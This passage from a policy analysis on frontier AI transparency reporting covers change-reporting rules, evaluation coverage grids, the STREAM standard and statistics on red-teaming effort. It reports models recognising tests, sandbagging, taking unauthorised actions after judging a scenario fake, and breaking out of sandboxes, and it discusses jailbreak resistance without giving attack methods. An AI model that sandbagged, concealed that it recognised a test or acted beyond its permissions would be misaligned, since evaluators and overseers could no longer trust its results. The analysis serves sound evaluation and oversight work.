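The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but does not define the term and leaves large developers to set the criterion in their frameworks. The New York State Senate's amended text does the same.

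Under this arrangement, a smaller frontier developer, below the revenue threshold, doesn't have to publish a framework but must still report on substantially modified versions, so it has to apply a criterion that nobody has written down. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, which gives them an incentive to keep the criterion vague and leave room to argue about what it requires. They can also revise the criterion, provided that they publish any material modification to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

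It is also unclear whether changing something other than the weights, such as the prompt or filters, modifies a "frontier model". Both statutes define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the prompt and filters. But the changes that count towards the computing threshold are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that the drafters mainly had the weights in mind. Because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, a modified version that stays inside the company does not require a transparency report, whatever the change.

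Anthropic's (2026) policy framework proposes a somewhat different test, under which developers would publish a system card whenever they release a covered model or add a major new capability. This would plausibly cover a powerful new tool. It would be less likely to cover a weakened safeguard, which makes an existing ability easier to reach but doesn't add a new one.

The EU Code starts from the developer's own argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that justification. The Code gives examples of such grounds:

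- a condition has come about that the developer had itself named as one that would defeat the justification
- the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more computing power per answer
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with the model or a similar one
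- better test methods, or other developments, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong

Several of these can happen without any change by the developer. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that analysis of how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release and feed into the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the update and a full reassessment before putting the changed model on the market. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

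The European test is better suited to judging a change, because it depends on whether the evidence still supports the release. But its key word, "materially", is also undefined, and the developer makes the first judgement. A company whose original justification was vague can more easily conclude that nothing has undermined it.

### Four changes under both sets of rules

The table applies the two tests to changes a developer might make in an ordinary month. It assumes that the changed system is available to the public.

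| Change | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Unclear | Update if behaviour changes enough to undermine the justification |
| Further fine-tuning | The clearest candidate, but the developer sets the threshold | Post-training is a listed example; update if the effect is material |
| New tool | Unclear | A listed example; update if the effect is material |
| Weaker filter | Unclear, but may breach the framework | Not a listed example; update if the justification relied on the filter |

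A new system prompt may only shorten the model's answers, or it may remove an instruction to refuse certain requests, and the length of the edit does not show how much effect it has. The Code requires signatories to include in the Model Report a specification of how they intend the model to operate, a requirement that GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* examines. The specification must contain the system prompt, so a new prompt can leave the report literally out of date even when the change is too minor to require an update.

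Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it fits most naturally under the American wording. But a developer might fine-tune a model for an afternoon to correct its French spelling, and few people would call that change substantial. Another short run could remove the model's tendency to refuse, so the size of a training run is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. The developer has to test the new version to know, which is a good reason for lighter tests after each phase of post-training.

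A new tool increases the possible consequences of using a model without changing its weights. If A lets a model that could only write code run it on computers connected to the internet, mistakes and misuse can do damage directly. The Code explicitly covers this change. A Californian developer could argue that the model is unmodified, and the state would find little in the statute's wording to counter this unless the developer's own framework treats tools as modifications.

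The weaker filter shows the American gap most clearly, because B's change from 0.5 to 0.7 may be the most dangerous of the four but does not alter the model. The state laws may still cover it indirectly. If B promised a certain level of filtering in its framework, the change would break that commitment, and if B knowingly kept describing the old filter as current, the ban on misleading statements might apply. In Europe, B must update its Model Report if its justification depended on the filter. B might dispute whether this is a "deliberate change to a model", and so whether it must finish the update before release, but the Code's treatment of tools suggests a broad reading.

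A common schema could avoid most of these arguments by listing the kinds of change that developers must always report: new weights, any new tool that lets the system act on something outside itself, and any reduction in a safeguard. Developers would lose some discretion and sometimes have to report a change that turned out to be harmless, but companies that made the same change would have the same duty to report it.

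### Too many changes to report

Developers can reasonably object that they change their systems constantly. If each edit to a prompt required a form, an approval and a new round of tests, safety staff would spend their time on paperwork and companies would put off useful fixes, including fixes to safeguards. Regulators would also receive far more records than they could read.

Reporting by risk class would answer much of this objection. Suppose A makes 900 changes in a quarter. Under the set criteria, six are high-risk, 94 are medium-risk and 800 are routine, such as corrected typing errors. A files a full record for each high-risk change, a single line for each medium-risk change and only the total for routine changes. It keeps the records of the routine changes, and an inspector or auditor checks a random sample to confirm that they were routine.

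The sample can be fairly small. If A had put 40 of the 800 routine changes (5%) in the wrong class, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. With only eight misclassified changes (1%), the chance would fall to a little under half. Random sampling is therefore a good way to catch a company that habitually understates its risks, but it can easily miss one serious change that someone hid or misjudged. The inspector should also check every routine change to a filter and every change made shortly before an incident.

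Testing is also less of a burden than the objection implies. Under the Code, a developer doing a new full assessment doesn't have to repeat the parts of earlier ones that are still appropriate. After changing the chemistry filter, B could rerun only its chemical weapons test, provided that the record gives the reason. Most of the remaining entries, such as the versions, the date and the approver, can come straight from logs that software teams already keep.

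The regulator would have to set the criteria for the classes, because a company that wrote its own could keep its workload down by calling almost every change routine. Even with common criteria, the number of high-risk changes is a poor measure of safety, because a developer that often improves its safeguards may report more such changes than one that neglects its safeguards. The share of high-risk changes that a developer retested before any customer used them is a better figure to publish. A developer that made 40 high-risk changes and retested them all in time has managed them better than one that made three and retested them a month late.

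## Evaluation coverage: what was tested, on which version, and what was left out

Retesting only repeats the tests a developer originally chose to run, so a developer that retests every high-risk change on time can still have a large gap in its testing. It may never have tested whether the model helps with cyberattacks, or how the model behaves with the tools the company's own staff give it.

A schema can expose such gaps with a grid. The rows are risk domains, or broad kinds of harm, and the columns are configurations, the forms in which people use the model. Four columns cover most cases:

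- **Without safeguards:** the model with its filters off, and usually with special training so that it rarely refuses. This shows what someone could get out of it after defeating its defences.
- **As released:** the system that customers use.
- **As an agent with tools:** the model working through long tasks on its own, for example with a browser or a computer.
- **In internal use:** the version and the access that the developer's staff have.

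The letters in this grid show where each of the two invented developers ran at least one adequate test.

| | Without safeguards | As released | As an agent with tools | In internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | A, B | A, B | A | none |
| Cyberattacks | A, B | A | A, B | B |
| Automated AI research | A | A | A, B | B |
| Harmful actions on the model's own initiative | A | A | A, B | B |
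| Manipulation of people | A | A | none | none |

A coverage ratio turns the grid into one number:

C = Σw·c / Σw

Here c is 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one, w is the weight the regulator gives the cell, and Σ sums over all 20 cells. If every cell has a weight of 1, A scores 14/20, or 70%, and B scores 9/20, or 45%.

A's lead depends on how the cells are weighted. A tested nothing in internal use, where B filled three cells. A regulator might give those cells a weight of 3 each, because staff often run a model before release, with fewer safeguards and with access to the company's own code. The weights would then total 26, and A would score 14/26 (54%) to B's 15/26 (58%). Any weight above about 2.7 puts B in front. Someone who sees only the ratio therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the companies' testing and how much from the regulator's choice of weights.

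Developers can also easily inflate the ratio. If A could mark the whole internal column "not applicable" and drop it from the sum, its unweighted score would rise to 14/15, or 93%, without any new tests. The regulator should therefore fix the list of cells, count an empty cell as empty whatever reason the developer gives, and print that reason in the cell. It should also publish the whole grid, so that a reader worried about manipulation can see that B never tested for it, and one worried about internal use can see that A's internal column is empty. The ratio is still useful for tracking one developer from year to year, as long as the cells and weights stay the same.

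### Which version a result belongs to

Each filled cell should cite the system version that the developer tested, which can be difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic states which of the two it used for each group of tests. In some biology tests, however, refusals lowered the scores, so Anthropic took several results from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training against harmful answers. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic had good reason to use it, but some scores in the "without safeguards" column therefore come from a model that nobody outside the company can use.

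When outsiders tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some of the answers they received came from a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's apps passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to retry on Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. Two careful testers could therefore report different scores for the same product. Each entry in the "as released" column should include which model answered and how the tester counted refusals.

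Outside evaluators may also receive a version that never reaches customers. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. The tests therefore probably overstated the released model's ability, which is a safer error than understating it, but an early version can just as easily be weaker.

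For tests by outside evaluators, the cell could also record how much access they had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send requests to the model and know very little about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and have comprehensive information about it.

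### What a filled cell should contain

A table cell containing only "biology test: 61%" is nearly useless. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives the most developed list of what else a reader needs. They drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, cover benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological dangers.

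| Category | Criteria | What the report should tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, what score would be evidence for or against it, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and of what kind, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
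| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing time allowed |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, the margin of error and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what to use instead |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast for the coming months, how long staff had to weigh the results, and any disagreements |

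Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no ordinary test has to meet all 28. For each criterion that applies, a report gets half a point for meeting a stated minimum, a full point for meeting a stricter standard, and otherwise nothing. The minimum for the model version criterion is to say which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether its safeguards were in place. If the developer tested only earlier versions, a full point also requires an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released model's.

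The illustrative figures in STREAM show why reports need to describe test conditions in detail. An imaginary model scores 47.3% on average under standard conditions. When the testers add scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task), give it more computing time and keep the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%. In a separate example, a developer decides in advance that a score under 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If that threshold applied here, the first result would be reassuring but the second would call for more testing, so a developer that published only the first would mislead readers even though the figure was accurate.

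The baseline matters for a similar reason. A score of 61% is alarming if specialists average 40% and much less so if they average 90%. Comparing a new model only with older ones is cheaper, but it can produce what McCaslin and colleagues call a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks only slightly more capable than the last while absolute capability rises to a dangerous level.

The standard requires information to be in the model report itself, so a human baseline published only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. A developer may leave out hazardous or secret details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report, much as METR did for Anthropic's redactions.

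### How three reports from 2025 measured up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from April to June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to fit it. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, and all three authors then settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. Only one analyst initially graded the Gemini report. Reed and colleagues also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections.

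No report came close to meeting all the criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Opus 4's best result was 11 of 23, and Gemini's was 5 of 19.

Counting the best treatment of each criterion in any of the three reports raises the total to 16 of 23 criteria at least partly met, eight of them fully. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already managed to publish. For example, all three companies used a form of the same virology test, but Google gave margins of error without scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores without margins of error. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level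 with them on the rest, though the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test. Readers of Google's report could see only that the new model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues discuss three of the seven at length:

- **A sample question.** Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, which leaves a reader unsure whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Developers may fear helping an attacker, or letting the question leak into the training data of later models. A single question with the sensitive words blacked out would avoid most of both risks.
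- **Full details of elicitation.** Companies may regard their methods as commercially valuable or useful to attackers. They could give the details to an outside body and have it confirm that the testing followed good practice.
- **What would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not say how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. Developers often weigh the evidence as a whole, which makes a rule hard to write in advance. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would signal more risk than expected, without a promise to be bound by it.

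The study covers only three reports, and they are not typical because the authors picked companies that already published more than most. Reports from other developers would probably have done worse. The study also covers only one kind of danger and one kind of test, and the authors accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They helped write STREAM, and a group with no stake in the standard might have questioned whether it needs all of its criteria. The counts are best used to identify common omissions in early 2025, not to rank companies.

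### What changed in 2026

Recent reports contain much more of what STREAM asks for. In its September card, Anthropic lists its chemical and biological tests by threat, and gives a threshold or human baseline for each automated test of help with known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, against a threshold of 0.80. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. The card also lists blind spots in Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour. For example, most audit sessions are in English, and few involve very long tasks or several AI agents working together.

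Anthropic also disclosed that it had updated its version of the virology question set, and gave old and new scores for two earlier models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, which is plausible. But a reader comparing cards from different months could mistake the effect of the updated questions for a change in the models, so each cell should include the version of the test as well as the version of the system.

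OpenAI now revises its reports after publication. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and had six change log entries by the end of the month. One corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests that OpenAI had run with the wrong settings. Others added appendices on further products or recorded updates to some of OpenAI's alignment tests. Corrections are welcome, but someone who saved the card on its first day has different figures from someone who reads it today. Anthropic (2026) likewise amended its card for Claude Mythos Preview a day after release, partly to remove a quotation that came from another model. A reporting schema would have to date each answer and keep any earlier versions.

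Companies still seldom explain what results would have changed their conclusions. Reviewing the card for Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asked what result would have shown that it had. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling in the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz objected that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could rule out that the model had passed the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic updated a stock-market filing to say that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models. Outsiders could challenge the judgement on research because Anthropic had said in advance what would count against it, whereas on biology they could only ask what would.

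### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen within months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but 39% on an edition labelled June to August 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects OpenAI's figures. The two scores alone don't show whether the newer problems are harder or the model's training data included some of the older ones.

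Saturation has different effects on different tests. If a model gets nearly everything right on a test of dangerous knowledge, the result may still be good evidence that it has the knowledge, but the developer can no longer use the test to show that a model is safe or to see how much more dangerous the next one is. A near-perfect score on a test of defences may mean only that the model has learned to resist the attacks in the test. OpenAI reports that Astra's success rate on one set of tests, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions, has reached 99.99%. It has also dropped two older tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them.

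Scores can also stop rising well below 100%, because some tests contain wrong answer keys or impossible tasks. Suppose a test has 200 questions and ten of the official answers are wrong. A perfect model would score about 95%, so one that scores 93% could gain credit for only four more questions. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks. Mowshowitz notes that some of the tasks can't be solved, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how much higher a model could score.

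Four entries for each test would reveal most cases of saturation:

- the score of the developer's previous model on the same version of the test
- the highest achievable score, once someone has removed faulty and impossible questions
- the date of the newest questions
- whether the developer plans to keep, replace or retire the test, and why

Anthropic already gives a reason for retiring one test, which asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic doubts that the score indicates whether the designs would work in a laboratory. The test is not saturated, since Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. If the test disappeared from next year's grid without explanation, Anthropic would appear to have cut its coverage, but the stated reason lets readers judge whether the change was sensible.

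A regulator could mark a cell as "saturated" when scores on its only test have no useful room to rise. The developer would still get credit for testing, but couldn't cite the cell as evidence of safety. Anthropic reasoned similarly about a test of whether its helpful-only model could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier, but the test appeared saturated and measured success against simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

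### Tests that models recognise

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model, released in September 2025, showed this awareness about 13% of the time in one set of tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspicion of a fake situation, the model expressed suspicion less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more often. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good results.

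In April 2026, about 29% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview showed the model privately considering whether it was being tested, according to hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the system card. Because this figure counts private consideration, it can't be compared with the 13% to show a trend. Anthropic made a direct comparison in November and found that its 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

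A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In one simulated months-long conversation, the model gave sensible support to a user who had grown dependent on it. The tool's output described the exchange as a scored exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the model apparently judged the situation to be fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in real use. These readings don't show how common either pattern is, because they came from an early version of the model and mostly from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged.

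The effect is most serious for the row on harmful actions taken on the model's own initiative, because those tests measure what a model chooses to do. A high score on a virology test still shows knowledge even if the model knew it was being tested, but a low score is more doubtful because the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 800 transcripts from tests of biological and hacking ability and found no sign that it had affected the results. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers told it to. Finding no sandbagging is therefore reassuring only if the developer has also shown that its check catches a model told to sandbag.

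The table gives illustrative fields for test recognition, with the main weakness of each.

| Field | What it would reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test transcripts in which the model voices suspicion | Open recognition | Falls if the model learns to keep quiet |
| Share in which internal readings suggest suspicion | Unspoken recognition | Depends on tools that researchers are still developing |
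| Change in misbehaviour when researchers suppress the suspicion | How far recognition affects the result | Suppression may alter other behaviour too |
| Share of deliberate sandbagging that the developer's check catches | Whether a clean check means anything | A model told to underperform may do it differently from one that decides to |
| Misbehaviour on replayed real tasks, beside the rate in invented scenarios | Whether staged tests give a false picture | Real tasks contain few high-stakes situations |

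The first field takes the least work to report and is the easiest to misuse. If B reported that voiced suspicion had dropped from 20% to 2%, readers could not tell from that figure whether its tests had become more realistic or B had trained the model not to mention its suspicions. Such training would leave the problem in place and make it harder to see. The first two fields should therefore always appear together, and nobody should rank companies by the first alone.

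Replaying real tasks is less artificial than using invented scenarios, so it gives better evidence about ordinary work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model, though this result still depends on what the monitor can detect. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

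### Good reporting on bad tests

STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could describe a saturated benchmark in perfect detail and collect every point without helping readers judge how dangerous the model is. If a regulator published STREAM scores as though they measured safety, developers would have a reason to prefer tests that are easy to document over tests that are hard to pass.

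The objection is right about what the scores mean, but the details are no less useful. For example, Anthropic explains that the automatic grading in the DNA screening test may reject some valid designs and accept others that would never produce a working virus. A specialist who reads this knows to give the result little weight, but could not have found the flaw if Anthropic had published only "1 of 10 pathogens". The concrete questions in STREAM also make empty answers harder to give. For instance, a developer has to state the qualifications of the people who wrote an answer key, whereas a vaguer form might have let it say that "experts" designed the test.

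The amount of writing is a more practical difficulty. If A ran two tests in each of its 14 filled cells and about 20 criteria applied to each test, it would have to write about 560 answers. McCaslin and colleagues found that many such answers need only a few sentences, but the total is still large, and the standard would need adapting for most of the other rows. A schema could ask for a short core on every test: the system and test versions, the safeguards in place, the number of questions and runs, the baseline, and the threshold with the date the developer set it. The developer would address the full set of criteria only for the tests on which it bases its safety conclusion. It should name those tests before it sees the results, or it could later describe a test with an alarming result as unimportant.

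Someone still has to judge whether the tests are any good. An auditor or regulator could pick two or three filled cells each year, without warning the developer, and ask independent specialists whether the tests could have detected the danger they were supposed to measure. If the specialists decided a test could not, its cell would count as empty in the next grid.

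## Red-teaming depth: reporting how hard testers tried

In red-teaming, unlike in a benchmark test, people or programs act as adversaries and keep changing their approach until the system fails or they stop trying. With frontier models, they often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards and obtains help the system should refuse. Finding one shows the developer a weakness to fix, but finding none may mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the testers lacked skill or time. Readers can't tell which if the developer writes only "we red-teamed the model".

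Official guidance doesn't yet fill this gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers best-practice advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It excludes red-teaming, though the network may cover it later.

In the table, two invented developers fill in an illustrative set of fields for tests of their safeguards against biological misuse. Both could truthfully say that they red-teamed their models.

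| Field | Developer A (invented) | Developer B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Ten software engineers | Two virologists and three security specialists |
| Independence | Employees who answer to the team that built the filters | Outside team on a fixed fee; one member left B 14 months ago |
| Version and access | 4.2-031, all safeguards on | 7.0-113, all safeguards on; testers could see which filter had blocked them |
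| Hours | 200 | 90 |
| Attempts | 300 | 1,150 |
| Success criterion | A complete answer to the one forbidden request tested | Answers to all eight forbidden requests, each at least half as useful as an unprotected model's |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the release date arrives | Stop after 90 hours |
| Result | No success | One success, after 31 hours |
| Fixes and retests | None | B changed a filter; the same attack then failed, as did 20 hours of new attempts |

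A spent more hours testing and found no weaknesses, but its testers knew no biology, tried only one request and were checking their own managers' work. B found a serious weakness and fixed it before release, so B's entry gives a reader more reason for confidence. None of the fields covers how the attack worked. Those details would help anyone who wanted to repeat it, so they should go only to the people who have to fix the weakness or verify the fix.

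### What 300 failed attempts can show

If a fraction p of attempts on a system succeed, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, that chance is just under 5% if p is 1%, and lower if p is higher. A's 300 failed attempts therefore put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives about the same bound.

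An attacker can try many times, and with a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A's clean result is therefore compatible with a system that a persistent attacker would almost certainly break. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker making 500 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, A would need about 29,000 failed attempts in a row.

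Even the 1% bound is too low for A, because real attempts are not independent. A tester whose idea fails usually tries a variation on it, and colleagues share ideas. If A's 300 attempts were all variations on six ideas, and all variations on the same idea succeeded or failed together, A would in effect have run six tests, and the bound would be 39%.

Most exercises fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians, who face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, estimate an effective number of observations:

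effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per tester, and ρ measures how alike one tester's results are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). If each of A's ten testers made 30 attempts and ρ were 0.3, the 300 attempts would give about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 9%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a clean run, because every result is the same. A regulator could set one assumed value of ρ for all developers, or require them to report the number of distinct approaches beside the number of attempts. The second option needs a rule for what makes an approach distinct, and testers would sometimes disagree about it.

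The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. Three hundred failed attempts by software engineers are weak evidence about what a virologist could do. Attackers' attempts are also not independent, because attackers can learn from each refusal and a method that works once may keep working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Someone who has one can expect most later requests to succeed, even if the average success rate was low before.

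Fixing a system during testing further reduces the evidence about the version that is released. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and succeed on the 80th and the 210th, and the developer repairs the system each time. The released version has then faced only the last 90 attempts, which put an upper bound of about 3% on the attack success rate. A schema should therefore require developers to report the number of attempts for each system version separately.

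The stopping rule matters because without one, a developer can test until it gets the result it wants. If 1% of attempts succeed, a batch of 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of containing no successes. A developer that runs up to five batches, changing nothing between them, has about a 90% chance of getting a batch with no successes, and could report only that one. B prevented this by fixing the length of its test in advance. The schema could also require developers to report every batch.

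### Effort to the first success

A determined attacker will often get through eventually, so it may be more useful to report how much work the first success took. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published such figures. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that makes the system comply with a high share of requests it should refuse. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system using a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

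A field that recorded only success or failure would not have shown this difference, because the UK AI Security Institute broke both systems. It had also found a universal jailbreak in every other system it had tested, so all of them would have had the same entry.

The comparison covers only two systems, and the published figures don't show how much the time would vary between experts. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also warns that a system's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answers might be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The 10-minute figure partly reflects work that other people had already published. An unchanged system could take seven hours to break one year and 10 minutes the next, so each figure needs a date.

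A single figure for a whole system would also mislead. The Institute found that the same model could take much longer to break on biological requests than on others, and that this time varied widely between developers, even among recent releases. More capable models were not reliably better defended. In a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Developers should therefore report red-teaming effort for each risk domain, using the same rows as the evaluation coverage grid.

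When testers fail, the entry should give the time they spent as a lower bound on the time needed. If A's team stopped after 200 hours without success, the entry should be "more than 200 hours", because nobody knows whether more time would have been enough. Averaging such entries as though they were exact would understate the strength of the best-defended systems.

Testers can also attack every system with the same fixed set of known jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used one such set and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to many universal jailbreaks. A fixed set allows a fairer comparison than the hours spent by different experts, but it doesn't measure how long someone would need to invent a new attack. A schema needs a separate field for each kind of result.

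Both also depend on what counts as success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, describes an exercise in which participants looked for one strategy that would work on eight target requests. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. The UK AI Security Institute uses "universal jailbreak" only for attacks whose answers are nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. An attack whose answers scored 60% as high as the unprotected model's would succeed under Anthropic's rule and probably fail under the Institute's.

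The same paper shows how much judgement can go into a simple count. The total number of attempts included only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because others might have been using the access for something else. The rule is sensible, but a developer with a different cut-off would get a different total from the same logs, so a common schema would have to set one rule for everybody. Participants also reported their own development time, and a common schema would do better to take those hours from the logs.

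### Recording the circumstances of a test

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers benchmarks. For the circumstances of outside testing more generally, including red-teaming, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It asks for the justifications, assumptions and limitations behind an evaluation, and for six kinds of context:

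- **Who** the testers were, including their expertise and track record
- **What** they tested and why, and which later changes would make the findings obsolete
- **How** they carried out the test and interpreted the results
- **Access and resources**, such as whether safeguards were on, and how much time, computing power and money the testers had
- **Integrity**, meaning who chose the testers and who paid them
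- **Review**, including any independent check of the methods and a way to submit corrections

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average across all items was 0.86. Among the six kinds of context, reports did best on what the testers evaluated, averaging 1.25. Only seven reports gave any information about access and three about integrity, none comprehensively, so the averages for those were 0.35 and 0.15. The scores measure how thoroughly each report described the work, regardless of how good the work was. A developer that had no independent review could still get full marks for that item by saying so and explaining why.

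SecureBio's more recent assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows what a reader gains from these details. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological dangers, examined two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. It ran automated tests, and three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. They found that the models usually steered risky questions towards safer answers, although some refusals still contained useful information.

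Because SecureBio gave its dates, a reader can see that it had access on at most six weekdays, far fewer than the 20 business days the EU Code recommends. The statement about the filter prevents a false comparison. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4 on one test, but GPT-5.4 had its filters on, so SecureBio drew no firm conclusion about how the new model would behave in public use. SecureBio also stated that it had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks. Without that statement, a developer could have presented 22 hours of expert conversation as evidence that its safeguards were hard to defeat.

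### Access and independence

The EU Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, unless an exemption applies. Access can include the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in 2025 and found wide differences. The longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders could not judge what they were able to do with the time. The Institute listed no information on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

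The companies also differed on who could publish the results. Google DeepMind's own staff wrote up the findings of its outside testers. OpenAI let evaluators publish without approval if they had tested the released model independently, but required approval for work done before release. A field for publication rights would show whether an evaluator was free to report a bad result.

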